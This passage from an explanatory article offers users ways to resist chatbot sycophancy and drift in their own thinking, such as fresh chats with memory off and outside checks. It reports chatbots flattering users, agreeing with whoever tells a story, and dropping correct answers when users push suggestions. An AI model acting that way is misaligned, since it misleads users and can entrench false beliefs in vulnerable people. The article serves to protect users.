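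Companies may not cooperate, since their commercial interests often conflict with openness. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for ways for users to donate their own data and laws that make companies report serious anomalies.

### What users can do

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, who use "drift" to mean changes in the user's own thinking and behavior, also propose simple routines for users, such as asking for the strongest counterargument. They outline how to test these routines but report no tests. Evidence for the most common advice is mostly indirect and comes from experiments on models or on related tasks.

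Starting a new chat is the best-supported remedy, because models behave worse with a long history that already contains errors. It works only if the user doesn't bring the chatbot's theory into the new chat. Opening with "given my attachment style, why do I cancel plans?" puts the chatbot's guess back into the context, and a stored memory can do the same. It is better to turn memory off and write down only what happened, including which plans were canceled, when, and what the user felt before and after. Even then, the chatbot may flatter the user in its first reply.

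Users could plausibly benefit from asking a chatbot for rival explanations. In the number experiment by Batista and Griffiths, more participants found the rule when the chatbot tried to contradict their guess than when it had no special instructions. But the chatbot in that experiment supplied real evidence about the rule, whereas a chatbot discussing someone's childhood can only suggest more possibilities. Users should therefore ask what would count against each explanation and then check outside the chat. For example, if the explanation is that they are tired by evening, they could arrange a lunch and see whether the problem remains.

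How the user asks may matter too. In the medical tests by Guo and colleagues, models often abandoned "none of the above" when the user suggested one answer after another. Asking for several explanations in one message, and saying that "there isn't enough information" is an acceptable answer, may make the model less likely to agree with an unsupported explanation than asking "could it be trauma?" and then "could it be my mother?"

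After a quarrel, the user can open a new chat with memory off and tell the story as the other person would. If the chatbot sided with the user before and now sides with the other person, its agreement was very weak evidence that the user was right. The test doesn't show who was right, and the user still has to imagine the other person's account fairly. Retelling the story also brings in the other person's point of view, which sycophantic replies may leave out.

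Users can show the conversation to someone else, who can check whether the user ever mentioned what the chatbot now treats as fact. That person needs to see the whole conversation, because a summary by the user or the chatbot may present guesses as findings. A friend may take the user's side as readily as the chatbot did, so someone with no stake in the matter may be a better choice, or a clinician if the user is losing sleep or acting on the belief.

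#### Advice that depends on noticing

Many of these routines start with the user noticing something, such as feeling unusually confident or finding a reply unusually persuasive. But Lopez-Lopez and colleagues themselves write that users are probably unaware of the changes in their thinking. Deeply absorbed users may take their confidence as a sign that they finally understand. Small had doubts, but she raised them with the same chatbot that was producing the story.

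Rules based on counting are easier to follow than rules that rely on self-awareness. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest treating repeated rephrasing of a question as a signal to pause or broaden the inquiry, which applies well to someone who keeps asking "but why?" A user could decide in advance to stop after asking the same question three times and return only with a new fact. The researchers recommend a minimum delay and at least one independent check for serious decisions. For example, someone might wait a week and talk to a sibling before confronting a parent about a memory that a chatbot suggested.

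A rule like this fails if the user drops it once the conversation becomes absorbing. Someone who knows they are prone to mania or obsessive reassurance-seeking could agree on the rule with a friend or therapist while they are well, and give that person permission to ask to see the chats. That person can then raise the subject without waiting for the user to notice a problem.
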